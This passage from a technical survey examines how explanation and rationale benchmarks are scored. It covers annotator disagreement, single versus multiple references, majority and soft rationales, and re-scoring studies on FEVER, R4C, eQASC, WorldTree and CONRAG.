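The last four terms vary around zero. Their standard deviations are 1.08 for the judge, 0.97 for the item, 0.48 for the pairing of writer and judge, and only 0.13 for the writer. If all four terms are zero, the judge accepts the explanation 91% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter than average accepts it 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient accepts it 97% of the time. Changing the writer term by one standard deviation in either direction gives acceptance rates of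 89% and 92%. These estimates are rough because there were only four judges.

Annotators also differed in how strictly they judged their own explanations. In a similar model, a typical annotator rejects 7% of their own explanations, compared with 21% for someone one standard deviation more self-critical and 2% for someone one standard deviation less so. Whether a label counts as variation or error therefore depends partly on how self-critical its annotator is.

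Chew and colleagues take the pairing term as a sign that some annotators share interpretations, since certain people accepted each other's explanations unusually often. They acknowledge that those people could instead share a bad habit, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences. The annotators also had similar backgrounds. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), who trained models to imitate each annotator's explanations in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, list them as three Master's students and a postdoc, aged 22 to 33.

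### How reading a reason affects judgement

Another problem is that an argument can change how plausible people find the answer it supports or attacks. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 commonsense questions, half from Social IQa, which concerns social situations, and half from CommonsenseQA. People rated the plausibility of the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each question, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

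Raters saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. The language model GPT-4o wrote the arguments, which added no evidence. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. The argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms, so privacy is hard to ensure.

Five people rated each answer under each condition, for a total of 3,000 new ratings. Palta and colleagues compared them with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. The table shows the average change in points.

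| Argument shown | Social IQa, correct answer | Social IQa, wrong answer | CommonsenseQA, correct answer | CommonsenseQA, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer always lowered its rating, and correct answers lost more than a full point. Arguments in favour made wrong answers look better but correct answers look worse. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may infer that it is only plausible. The overall shift in ratings was statistically significant in every condition except arguments in favour on Social IQa.

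Some of the changes could come from differences between the new raters and those in the earlier study. Comparing the new ratings with each other avoids this problem. People who saw an argument for the answer rated it 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than people who saw an argument against it, depending on the dataset and whether the answer was correct.

The effect in VariErr NLI may be smaller. Its annotators read single sentences by other annotators, while Palta and colleagues used GPT-4o because people in a pilot study found its arguments the most convincing. Their raters also judged answers, while the VariErr annotators judged whether an explanation made sense for a label. But the VariErr annotators reconsidered their own explanations while seeing everyone else's, including arguments for other labels. Some of them probably noticed real mistakes, as the annotator who wrote "5 dollars for a piece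 of newspaper" seems to have done. Others may have given up a defensible reason because another sounded better.

### Safeguards for a validity round

To separate these cases, some annotators could label the items again after a month without reading any explanations. If they abandon their labels about as often as annotators who do read explanations, the explanations are not causing the changes. VariErr NLI already provides half of this comparison, because its annotators chose their labels before seeing anyone else's reasons.

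Researchers could also show each explanation alone to some judges and alongside its rivals, in random order, to others. Showing arguments on both sides would not be enough to keep judges neutral, since it still lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.65 to 0.75 points in Palta and colleagues' experiment. It would help to ask judges separately whether they believe the label and whether the explanation would support it. They could then accept or reject an argument on its quality, whether or not they believe the answer.

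High acceptance rates are hard to interpret unless we know how often judges accept bad explanations. Suppose one explanation in ten is bad. Judges who accept 95% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones accept 90% overall, but so do judges who accept nine out of ten at random. Researchers can tell the two kinds of judge apart by planting explanations they know are bad, such as ones that misread the premise, and counting how many the judges accept.

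More judges would also help, especially if they came from different backgrounds. Chew and colleagues recommend that each judge evaluate explanations from every writer, and evaluate some of them more than once. As with repeated highlighting, the repeat evaluations would show whether a judge applies a consistent standard.

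## What a single reference does to a score

Even when judges accept several reasons for an answer, a benchmark may keep only one of them as its reference. Suppose a review of a comedy contains the phrases "never funny" (A) and "hardly original" (B), and either one is enough to show that the review is negative. Half of all annotators mark A, the other half mark B, and the reference comes from one annotator chosen at random.

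A model that marks A gets an F1 of 1 if the reference is A and 0 if it is B, so its expected score is 0.5. Another model marks both phrases. Whichever phrase is the reference, this model's four marked words include both words of it, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. The second model has the higher expected score, although no annotator marked both phrases.

Other overlap metrics rank the two models differently.

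| Metric | Expected score for marking A | Score for marking A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| IoU without a threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IoU must exceed 0.5, with both phrases treated as one span | 0.50 | 0 |
| IoU must exceed 0.5, with each phrase treated as its own span | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The third row is zero because the IoU is exactly 0.5, which just fails ERASER's threshold. But DeYoung and colleagues define IoU for pairs of spans. If A and B are in different parts of the review, one of the model's two spans matches perfectly, and the F1 is 0.67. The evaluation library ferret computes IoU over all the marked words at once, with no threshold, as in the second row. If a paper reports "IoU" without these details, the number could therefore be any of three scores for the same highlight.

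ERASER borrowed IoU from computer vision. *A sharper definition of alignment for Panoptic Quality* describes a rule from that field that matches a predicted image segment to a true one only if their IoU is more than 0.5. True segments do not overlap, so this strict threshold prevents a prediction from matching two of them, because it would have to share more than half its area with each. If an IoU of exactly 0.5 were enough, a highlight covering A and B would match both phrases.

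### More than two reasons

Suppose a review has $K$ equally popular reasons of the same length, with no words in common. A model that marks one of them has an expected F1 of $1/K$. A model that marks all of them has a precision of $1/K$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{K} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{K} + 1} = \frac{2}{K+1}$$

| Number of reasons | Expected F1 for marking one | F1 for marking all |
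|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Both scores approach zero as the number of reasons grows, even though neither model marks an irrelevant word. A model that marks $m$ of the $K$ reasons has an expected F1 of $2m/(K(m+1))$, so marking another reason always raises its expected F1. Expected IoU without a threshold is $1/K$ however many reasons the model marks.

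Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, explain why F1 rewards this kind of hedging. They prove that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by selecting every item whose probability of being correct is at least half the best achievable F1. In the two-phrase example, each word has a probability of 0.5 and the best F1 is 0.67, so the cut-off is 0.33 and all four words pass. They also show that a classifier that cannot tell items apart does best by selecting everything, which they consider undesirable when few items are correct. Developers who tune a model for F1 against single references may therefore teach it to mark reasons it did not use.

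### Human–human agreement is not an upper limit

Annotators choose some reasons more often than others. Suppose a review has three separate two-word reasons, and 50%, 30% and 20% of annotators mark them. Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who mark reason $i$. A model that chooses reasons with the same frequencies as people has an expected F1 of $\sum p_i^2$, the probability that two independent choices match, which is 0.38 here. A model that always gives the most common reason has an expected F1 equal to the largest $p_i$, which is 0.5.

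| What the model marks | Expected F1 |
|---|---|
| One reason, chosen with human frequencies | 0.38 |
| Always the most common reason | 0.50 |
| The two most common reasons | 0.53 |
| All three reasons | 0.50 |

The first row is also the human–human agreement, since two randomly chosen people match with the same probability. People score only 0.38 against each other, although each gave a sufficient reason. A model can beat that score just by being more predictable than people. In general, $\sum p_i^2$ is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share, and it equals that share only if all the reasons people give are equally common.

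Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations of ordinary labelling. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it always chose the likelier label, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one. The model still tended to score higher when the annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.48), so human–human agreement was informative. The model could also score below human–human agreement if the annotators used information it lacked.

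Dividing a model's score by human–human agreement doesn't always correct it. In the two-phrase example, the model that marks A gets a fair score of 1.0, but the model that marks both gets 1.33. With three unequally common reasons, the most common one gets 1.32 and the least common gets 0.53, though both are sufficient.

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, reject this kind of rescaling for grammar correction. They estimate that short sentences have more than 1,000 valid corrections on average. With two references per sentence, a perfect system that chose corrections as people do would score only 0.42 on F0.5 (a version of F1 that gives precision more weight), below the scores of two existing systems.

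Choshen and Abend attribute such scores to systems making only a few targeted changes. Suppose a system is 90% sure that a phrase is wrong and has an 80% chance of finding a valid correction, but the references cover only a tenth of what people would write. Correcting the phrase earns credit 8% of the time, while leaving it alone earns credit 10% of the time, which is the chance that the phrase was right. This rewards correcting too little, whereas F1 on highlights rewards marking too much. In both cases, having only one or a few references favours some strategies over others, and dividing every score by the same number can't change how the strategies rank.

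### Scoring against a set of references

Researchers who have several rationales for an input can keep them all as a set-valued reference, a collection in which any rationale may count as correct. They then need a rule for combining the comparisons into one score. The next table applies three rules to the two-phrase example and adds a third model, which marks only "funny" and "original". These words come from both phrases, but on their own they suggest that the review is positive.

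| Scoring rule | Marks A | Marks A and B | Marks "funny" and "original" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 over the references | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| F1 with the best-matching reference | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| F1 with one reference containing all marked words | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The mean equals the expected score against one random reference. Averaging makes the result depend less on luck, but it still penalises the model that marks A. Of the three rules, only the best match gives full marks to a complete reason that half of the annotators gave and ranks it above the misleading mixture.

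The mean can't separate those two highlights because it depends only on how often people marked each word. If all references have the same length $|H|$, and $q_w$ is the share of annotators who marked word $w$, then

$$\text{mean } F_1 = \frac{2\sum_{w \in M} q_w}{|M| + |H|}$$

where $M$ is the set of words that the model marks. Every word in A and B has a share of 0.5, so any two of the four words get the same score.

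The choice of rule should depend on the purpose. The best match tests whether a model gives a reason that somebody would give, and the mean tests how typical its reason is. The union, which combines all the marked words into one reference, suits tasks where the model should find all the evidence. But a model that relies on A alone can't get full marks against the union without also marking words it did not use.

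A model can also give several rationales separately, and medical imaging has metrics for that case. *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) pairs predicted outlines with human ones to maximize total IoU, then averages the IoU of the pairs. If a model gives A and B separately, each is paired with its own reference and the score is 1.0. If it merges them into one highlight, the score is 0.5. The score is also 0.5 if the model gives only A, because nothing matches B.

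Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, also compare how often the model and people give each answer. They tested models on lung scans in which four radiologists had outlined possible abnormalities. With $d = 1 - \text{IoU}$ as the distance between two outlines, their measure is

$$D^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(S,S')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y')]$$

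Here $S$ and $S'$ are two independent outputs of the model, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent human answers. Lower scores are better. In the two-phrase example, a model that marks A half the time and B half the time scores a perfect 0. A model that always marks A scores 0.5, as does one that always marks both. This measure is useful for testing whether a model reproduces the variety of human reasons. It is less suitable for judging a single explanation, because a model that faithfully reports one good reason gets a poor score for not having others.

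### What aggregation loses

Many researchers merge the annotations into one reference before scoring, usually by majority vote. In the two-phrase example, a vote among three annotators produces A half the time and B half the time, depending on who is on the panel. The expected scores are still 0.5 and 0.67, so paying for three annotations per review instead of one doesn't fix the problem.

With an even number of annotators, the result can depend on how the researcher breaks ties. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps every word that at least half of the annotators marked, so an even split between A and B keeps both phrases. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) requires more than half, so the same split keeps no words. Ties can easily occur, since some HateXplain posts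 have highlights from only two people.

A majority vote can also create a rationale that nobody gave. Suppose a review complains about the acting ($a$), the plot ($b$) and the sound ($c$), using the same number of words for each, and any two complaints are enough for the verdict. Three annotators mark $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. Each complaint gets two votes, so the majority rationale is $\{a,b,c\}$, which has one more complaint than the verdict needs. A model that marks all three gets a perfect score, while each annotator gets 0.8 for leaving one out.

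Such mixtures are sometimes harmless. Kurniawan and colleagues give the example of two people who highlight a complaint about losing a job. One marks "I was fired from work" and the other only "fired from work", and they also choose different boundaries for a second phrase. A majority vote keeps the words they share. The result matches neither annotator's highlights, but it still expresses the reason both gave.

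Kurniawan and colleagues also tested how much majority rationales differ from real ones, using data from an Australian charity that connects people with volunteer lawyers. On average, five lawyers read each description of a legal problem, chose the relevant areas of law, and highlighted the words that supported each choice. For each description and area of law, the researchers took the lawyer whose highlights best matched the majority's. These lawyers' highlights had a word-level F1 of 94.2% against the majority's, and the researchers conclude that the majority rationales are realistic. But the figure is probably too high, because each lawyer's own highlights contributed to the majority. They acknowledge this problem and note that cases with few annotators dominate the estimate.

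A soft rationale gives each word the share of annotators who marked it. Muscato and colleagues favour this format because it preserves disagreement that a majority vote removes. It records how many people marked each word, but not which words they marked together. In the two-phrase example, "never", "funny", "hardly" and "original" each have a value of 0.5. They would have the same values if half of the annotators had marked "never" and "hardly" and the other half "funny" and "original".

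A model that marks "never funny" matches half of the annotators perfectly in the first case and none in the second, so its best-match score falls from 1.0 to 0.5. But any metric that compares the model only with the soft rationale must give the same score in both cases, because the soft rationale is the same. Kohl and colleagues describe a similar problem with images. If a patch of fur under a sofa could belong to a cat or a dog, a program can report that each pixel is 50% cat and 50% dog, but this omits that all the pixels must belong to the same animal. Researchers can avoid losing this kind of information by publishing each annotator's marks as well as the averages.

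### Overlapping reasons and lucky matches

Rationales with no words in common are an extreme case. If two equally popular rationales of the same length share half their words, a model that marks one of them has an expected F1 of 0.75, and a model that marks both gets 0.80. Marking both raises the expected score by 0.05, compared with 0.17 when the rationales share no words.

A majority rationale can also leave out words that one person adds to a core most people share. In Muscato and colleagues' example of a post about immigration, a model trained on majority rationales marked the same six words as one of the three annotators. A model trained on soft rationales marked all nine words that any annotator had marked.

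| Scoring rule | Six-word highlight | Nine-word highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 over the three annotators | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| F1 with the best-matching annotator | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 with the majority | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1 with the union | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The nine-word highlight scores best only against the union. Muscato and colleagues see this as a sign that training on soft rationales captures human diversity better. It might be, but one long highlight can't show whether the model has learned several points of view or just to mark more words.

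Scoring a rationale by its best match also has a weakness, because each additional reference gives a bad rationale another chance to match. Suppose a program marks two random words in a 20-word review, and the references are two-word phrases that don't overlap. Its expected best-match F1 is 0.10 with one reference, 0.19 with two and 0.39 with five, while its expected mean F1 over the references stays at 0.10.

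Kurniawan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be on real data. They scored a trained model and a program that marked words at random, first against the majority rationale and then against the best-matching lawyer's rationale.

| Reference | Random marks, word F1 | Trained model, word F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the lawyers | 27.2% | 53.0% | 25.8 points |
| Best-matching lawyer | 42.4% | 57.1% | 14.7 points |

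Both scores rose under the more generous rule, but the random program gained far more. Its recall hardly changed, while its precision rose from 17% to 31%. The precision of random marks is roughly the share of the text's words that are in the reference, so the best-matching references must have been much longer than the majority ones. The random program marked about two thirds of each text, and a long highlight tends to match a long reference best.

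Researchers who use the best match should therefore report what random rationales of the same length would score under the same rule. DeYoung and colleagues reported random scores for AUPRC, but not for token F1 or IoU. Researchers can also correct the model's score for chance with the formula for Cohen's kappa, using the random score in place of chance agreement. After this correction, the trained model scores 0.35 against the majority and 0.26 against the best-matching lawyer, although its uncorrected score was higher against the lawyer.

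Even a corrected score does not require the model to be consistent. Kurniawan and colleagues point out that the best match may come from a different lawyer each time, so the set of chosen references may not resemble any one lawyer's judgement. They suggest comparing the model with the single best lawyer across the whole dataset, but could not easily do so because each lawyer may have read only some of the descriptions.

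## Re-scoring with more than one reference

Some benchmarks already accept several rationales for one answer. Researchers can use these benchmarks to check how much scores and rankings change when a model gets credit for a good reason that the first annotator did not give.

### Evidence sets in FEVER

FEVER is a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which systems had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, they also had to return the sentences that justified their choice.

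The reference for each claim is a collection of evidence sets, each a minimal group of sentences that fully supports or refutes the claim. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the US needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

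The contest's main score is the share of claims for which a system gives the correct label and, if the label requires evidence, returns at least one complete evidence set. Systems get no credit for an incomplete set and no extra credit for a second complete one. The score doesn't directly penalize irrelevant sentences, so the runner-up scored 62.5% even though only 22% of its evidence matched the references. The system with the most precise evidence (92%) came fourth with 57.4%.

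The evidence sets are mostly correct but incomplete. *FEVER* (2018), which introduced the dataset, had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no time limit, for every usable sentence for 1% of the data. The experts' collection included 95% of the evidence that ordinary annotators had chosen, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of what the experts found.

After the contest, volunteers read evidence the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled as supported or refuted, 280 of them single sentences. They also found evidence for 87 claims labelled as lacking it. These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because Thorne and colleagues favored claims that many systems had got wrong. They also favored evidence from high-scoring systems, so unusual evidence from a low-scoring one was less likely to become a reference.

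Thorne and colleagues do not report new scores, but their results show that new evidence could raise a system's score only so far, because the system can gain only from claims that it labelled correctly without returning a complete set of evidence.

| Place | Score | Highest possible score with more evidence sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 61.1% |

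More complete references could therefore reorder the top three systems. The fourth could overtake any of them only if the labels of some claims also changed.

### Three written explanations in R4C

For R4C, Inoue and colleagues asked three people to explain each answer independently. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several articles. The researchers tested 256 crowdworkers and kept 45. Each worker answered the question, then wrote the reasoning as a series of short steps, and earned 30 cents. The researchers discarded explanations of wrong answers and kept only questions that still had three explanations, which left 4,588 questions.

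The scoring program compares a model's explanation with each of the three references and uses the one with the highest total similarity. This can favor a long reference over a better match. Suppose a model writes three steps. One reference has two steps that match perfectly, for a total of 2.0 and an F1 of 0.80. Another has five steps and a total of 2.1, so the program picks it, even though its F1 is only 0.53. Choosing the reference with the highest F1 would avoid this.

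Workers wrote new explanations for 100 questions. These explanations had an average F1 of 69.0% when scored against one reference, 73.2% against two and 75.6% against three.

Part of this gain comes from extra references supplying synonyms rather than different reasoning. Scores for the relations in each step rose by 14.5 points, compared with 8.0 for the things they link. One worker may write "is in" where another writes "is located in", and the similarity measure only compares spelling. Inoue and colleagues scored their two simple programs only against all three references (F1 of 16.5% and 55.4%), so we can't tell whether extra references changed the gap between programs and people.

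### Rated chains in eQASC

Judging an explanation is usually quicker than writing one. Jhamtani and Clark used a search engine to find 20 facts related to each question and its answer. For each fact, they searched for up to four more that shared a word with it and a word with the question or answer. They kept the ten highest-scoring pairs, or chains, per question, which gave 98,780 chains for 9,980 questions.

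Three crowdworkers judged each chain, and about 26% of the chains were valid. Agreement was only fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.37). Jhamtani and Clark treated a chain as invalid when there was no majority, which keeps out some bad chains but probably some good ones too.

One of their scores is the share of questions for which a model ranks any of the valid chains first. Their best model scored 0.55, compared with 0.47 for the search engine's own ranking and about 0.24 for a random choice. No model could score above 0.76, because 24% of questions had no valid chain among the candidates.

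Storks, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds*, found that the same search finds the one gold chain from QASC, the original dataset, for only 34% of test questions. Since 76% of the questions have a valid chain among the candidates, at least 42% have a valid chain but not the gold one. Scoring against the gold chain alone would count all of these as failures.

Storks and colleagues nevertheless compared their search methods by how often each found the gold chain, and the best found it for 36% of questions. They could not simply use eQASC's ratings instead, because their methods can return chains that nobody has rated. The small improvement may mean that their methods find better chains, or only that they find chains closer to the ones QASC's annotators happened to choose.

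### Science teachers re-rate the references

The chains in eQASC have two facts. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies longer explanations, with an average of six facts and as many as 16. It uses WorldTree, a collection of 4,400 science exam questions with one reference explanation each.

The correct answer to a question about what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from the land is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that a tree is a plant, roots are part of a plant, plant roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing something that inhibits a process causes that process to happen. One model's explanation was that tree roots decrease soil erosion, clearing a forest means cutting down trees, and soil erosion increases with deforestation. The two explanations make the same argument but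 share no facts, so the automatic score was zero.

To find out how much the references missed, the researchers recruited three science teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience. Rating all 9,000 facts in the WorldTree database for every question would have required about 40 million judgments, so the researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the reference explanations and shortlisted the 20 facts that each model ranked highest for a question. After they added any missing reference facts, the shortlists averaged 29 facts. Two teachers rated each fact as irrelevant, extra detail, important or core.

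The teachers rated 126,000 facts. They considered 98.5% of the reference facts relevant, but they found 80,600 relevant facts that the references left out, about 18 per question. The count of missing facts depends on how strictly we define relevance. The teachers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.46), and Jansen and colleagues rounded average ratings up, so a fact counted as extra detail even if one teacher thought it was irrelevant. About 43,600 of the missing facts were rated important or core, including 7,200 rated core.

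The researchers then tested how well three models ranked the facts for each question. They used mean average precision, which is higher when a model puts relevant facts near the top.

| Model | Trained on | Score against original references | Score counting extra detail or above | Score counting important or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original references | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | Original references | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
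| TFR-BERT | Teachers' ratings | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

TFR-BERT went from last to first when only important and core facts counted, but stayed last when extra details counted. It also led on a measure that uses all four levels of the teachers' scale. Jansen and colleagues conclude that limited references may make it impossible to compare models meaningfully. But TFR-BERT had trained on the teachers' ratings and its rivals had not, so the new test favored it, as the old test had favored them. The result shows that the choice of reference can reverse a ranking, but not that TFR-BERT was better all along.

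### Judging whole explanations by hand

A list of relevant facts may still leave a gap in the argument, so Jansen and colleagues examined complete explanations from three models for 50 questions. Each model's explanations averaged about eight facts. T5 generates its explanation as text, TFR-BERT returns its eight top-ranked facts, and the schema model fills in templates for scientific topics.

The automatic test counted an explanation as complete only if it contained every reference fact the teachers had rated important or core. For the manual test, one of the paper's authors judged whether the facts led from question to answer without a significant gap. The combined score in the next table is the harmonic mean of completeness and relevance (the share of facts that are relevant).

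| Model | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, manual | Combined score, automatic | Combined score, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Schema model | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Manual judgement at least doubled every model's completeness score. The schema model's combined score had been almost twice T5's, but the two tied when a person read their explanations. TFR-BERT remained clearly ahead.

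An author made these judgements, and someone who expects automatic scores to be too low may be lenient. However, one of the teachers also judged completeness and agreed with the author 89% of the time. If the teacher accepted about as many explanations as the author did, kappa is roughly 0.78, so personal leniency probably doesn't explain why scores doubled. The tie is less certain, because with 50 questions per model, the margin of error on the difference in completeness is about 0.19 in either direction. TFR-BERT's lead of 0.28 is larger than that margin.

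The shortlists may have disadvantaged T5 in the automatic test. The three models used 327 facts that the teachers had never rated, which the automatic score gave no credit. Manual judgement raised T5's relevance from 0.53 to 0.82, but the schema model's only from 0.74 to 0.79. The schema model's facts were more likely to have a rating because it used BERT's rankings to choose its templates and drop weak facts, and BERT had also helped choose which facts the teachers rated.

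### Alternative chains that left the ranking unchanged

A more recent analysis, *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026), found less effect on rankings. It tested systems that search a collection of documents for a chain of connections between two named things. One question was how Mickey Mouse and Walt Disney are related, and the reference chain goes through Minnie Mouse. The paper's own system, ConRAG, scored zero for a good answer that went through Ub Iwerks, who drew the first sketches of Mickey and worked closely with Disney.

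To see how often this happened, they took 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and examined the answers that reproduced no link from the reference. They set aside answers that gave no chain, denied any connection, left a gap between the endpoints, skipped the middle step, or only used other names for things in the reference. They then judged the remaining chains without knowing which system produced them. A chain was valid only if the system's own documents supported every link, the chain connected the endpoints, and every step had substance.

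Of ConRAG's remaining chains, 70 of 80 were valid on the MuSiQue dataset and 58 of 61 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The next table shows how many of 1,000 questions each system got right under three standards. The "reference only" columns count answers with at least one exact link from the reference, and the next column for each dataset adds the valid alternatives. The "other names" columns also add answers that differed from the reference only in the names they used.

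| System | MuSiQue, reference only | MuSiQue, with alternatives | MuSiQue, with other names too | 2Wiki, reference only | 2Wiki, with alternatives | 2Wiki, with other names too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAG | 380 | 450 | 526 | 643 | 701 | 780 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 300 | 358 | 437 | 489 | 550 | 617 |
| LightRAG | 276 | 316 | 370 | 496 | 557 | 698 |
| Naïve RAG | 253 | 308 | 397 | 369 | 419 | 497 |
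| PathRAG | 238 | 258 | 304 | 353 | 401 | 523 |

Accepting valid alternatives did not change the order on either dataset. ConRAG's lead grew from 80 to 92 questions on MuSiQue and shrank from 147 to 144 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Accepting other names does change the ranking, although Bänziger and colleagues don't calculate the new one. Naïve RAG overtakes LightRAG on MuSiQue, and PathRAG overtakes Naïve RAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These totals are rough because nobody checked the renamed chains for validity. Still, strict name matching seems to have distorted this ranking more than the missing alternatives did.

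The analysis has other limits. It covers one sample of questions per dataset, and the paper does not say who judged the chains.

### Why one ranking changed and the other did not

In both studies, the best system stayed first when researchers accepted other good explanations. The studies disagree only about the systems below it, and several differences in their design could explain that.

Many of the failures in the ConRAG study were missing explanations, which extra references can't fix. ConRAG matched no reference link on 620 MuSiQue questions, and on 403 of those it gave no chain at all. The proportion was even higher for the other four systems on that dataset. The WorldTree models always returned some facts, so a human judge had more to accept.

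The automatic tests also differed in strictness. In the ConRAG analysis, a single matching link was enough, and most chains had only two links. In WorldTree, one missing important fact made an explanation incomplete. A good answer can fail more easily when the test is strict and the explanation is long.

The five systems in the ConRAG study differed mainly in how they searched, and all used GPT-4o and the same instructions to write their answers. This may be why they gained similar amounts, except for LightRAG and PathRAG on MuSiQue, whose alternative chains were often invalid. The WorldTree models were built in very different ways, and the teachers' shortlists suited some better than others. A missing reference does little harm to a ranking if it lowers every system's score by the same amount, so similar systems are safer to compare against one reference.

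### Training on majority, union and soft rationales

Researchers can also use several people's highlights to train a model. Muscato and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers on four kinds of merged rationale: majority votes, unions (every word that anyone marked), randomly sampled words, and soft rationales. They conclude that "softer" representations, which for them include unions and random samples, score better on both traditional and soft metrics.

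The next table shows how well one family of models agreed with human highlights. These models learn to put their attention weights on the words people marked. The two soft versions differ in their loss, the formula that training minimises.

| Training rationale | HateXplain IoU | HateXplain token F1 | HateXplain AUPRC | HateBRXplain IoU | HateBRXplain token F1 | HateBRXplain AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
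| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | **0.716** | **0.745** | **0.831** |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random words | **0.557** | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft, KL-divergence loss | 0.530 | **0.681** | **0.798** | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Soft, "soft loss" | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

The conclusion holds better on HateXplain, where a soft version leads on token F1 and AUPRC. On HateBRXplain, the model trained on majority votes leads on all three measures, with an IoU of 0.716 against 0.429 for the better soft version. HateBRXplain's annotators agreed more with each other, so taking a majority vote removed less disagreement.

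The results for the other family of models are also mixed. On HateXplain, soft training raised token F1 from 0.504 to 0.552 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435. On HateBRXplain, majority training was better on both metrics.

Even the HateXplain result is weak evidence for soft rationales. The two soft versions differ by 0.158 in IoU, while the better one differs from the majority model by only 0.009. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the choice between soft and majority rationales. The model trained on random words has the highest IoU, which suggests that small differences in IoU mean little.

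Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so luck could also explain some of the differences. Their significance tests don't address this, because they compare traditional metrics with soft metrics rather than majority training with soft training.

They also asked five people to rate a model's highlights for 40 HateXplain posts, and the raters often disagreed. For a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two people gave the highlights 4 out of 5 for plausibility, and the others gave 3, 2 and 1. All the highlights came from the soft model, so the study can't show whether people would prefer them to the majority model's.

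### A separate reference for each annotator

A researcher can train a model to imitate each annotator and score it against that person's explanations, instead of merging the annotations. Sarumi and colleagues did this with the four annotators in VariErr NLI. A classifier predicts which labels a given annotator would choose, and a text generator writes the explanation they might give.

The generator has two versions. One takes a description of the annotator and the classifier's label probabilities as text. The other takes the classifier's internal representation of the item and the annotator.

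| Version | Label F1 | ROUGE-L | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier without explanations | 70.5 | – | – |
| Generator reads text | 92.3 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Generator receives internal representation | 93.9 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues' claim that modelling explanations caused the large rise in label F1 is doubtful. By their own description, the classifier stays fixed while the second version's generator learns to explain, so that learning can't have improved the classifier's labels. The first version's label score is also hard to interpret, because its generator saw the annotator's correct labels during training.

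The explanation scores don't show whether the models learned individual ways of reasoning. ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, ranged from 17.9 to 34.1 across annotators in the second version, but this may be because some people write more predictably. A better test would also compare each generated explanation with the other three annotators' explanations. If it matched those just as closely, the model would have learned how people explain NLI items in general. Sarumi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

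Even when the reference comes from the right person, the score may also fail to measure quality. One generated explanation ends with "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)", apparently copied from the generator's input. No annotator would write this, but it barely lowers a word-overlap score.

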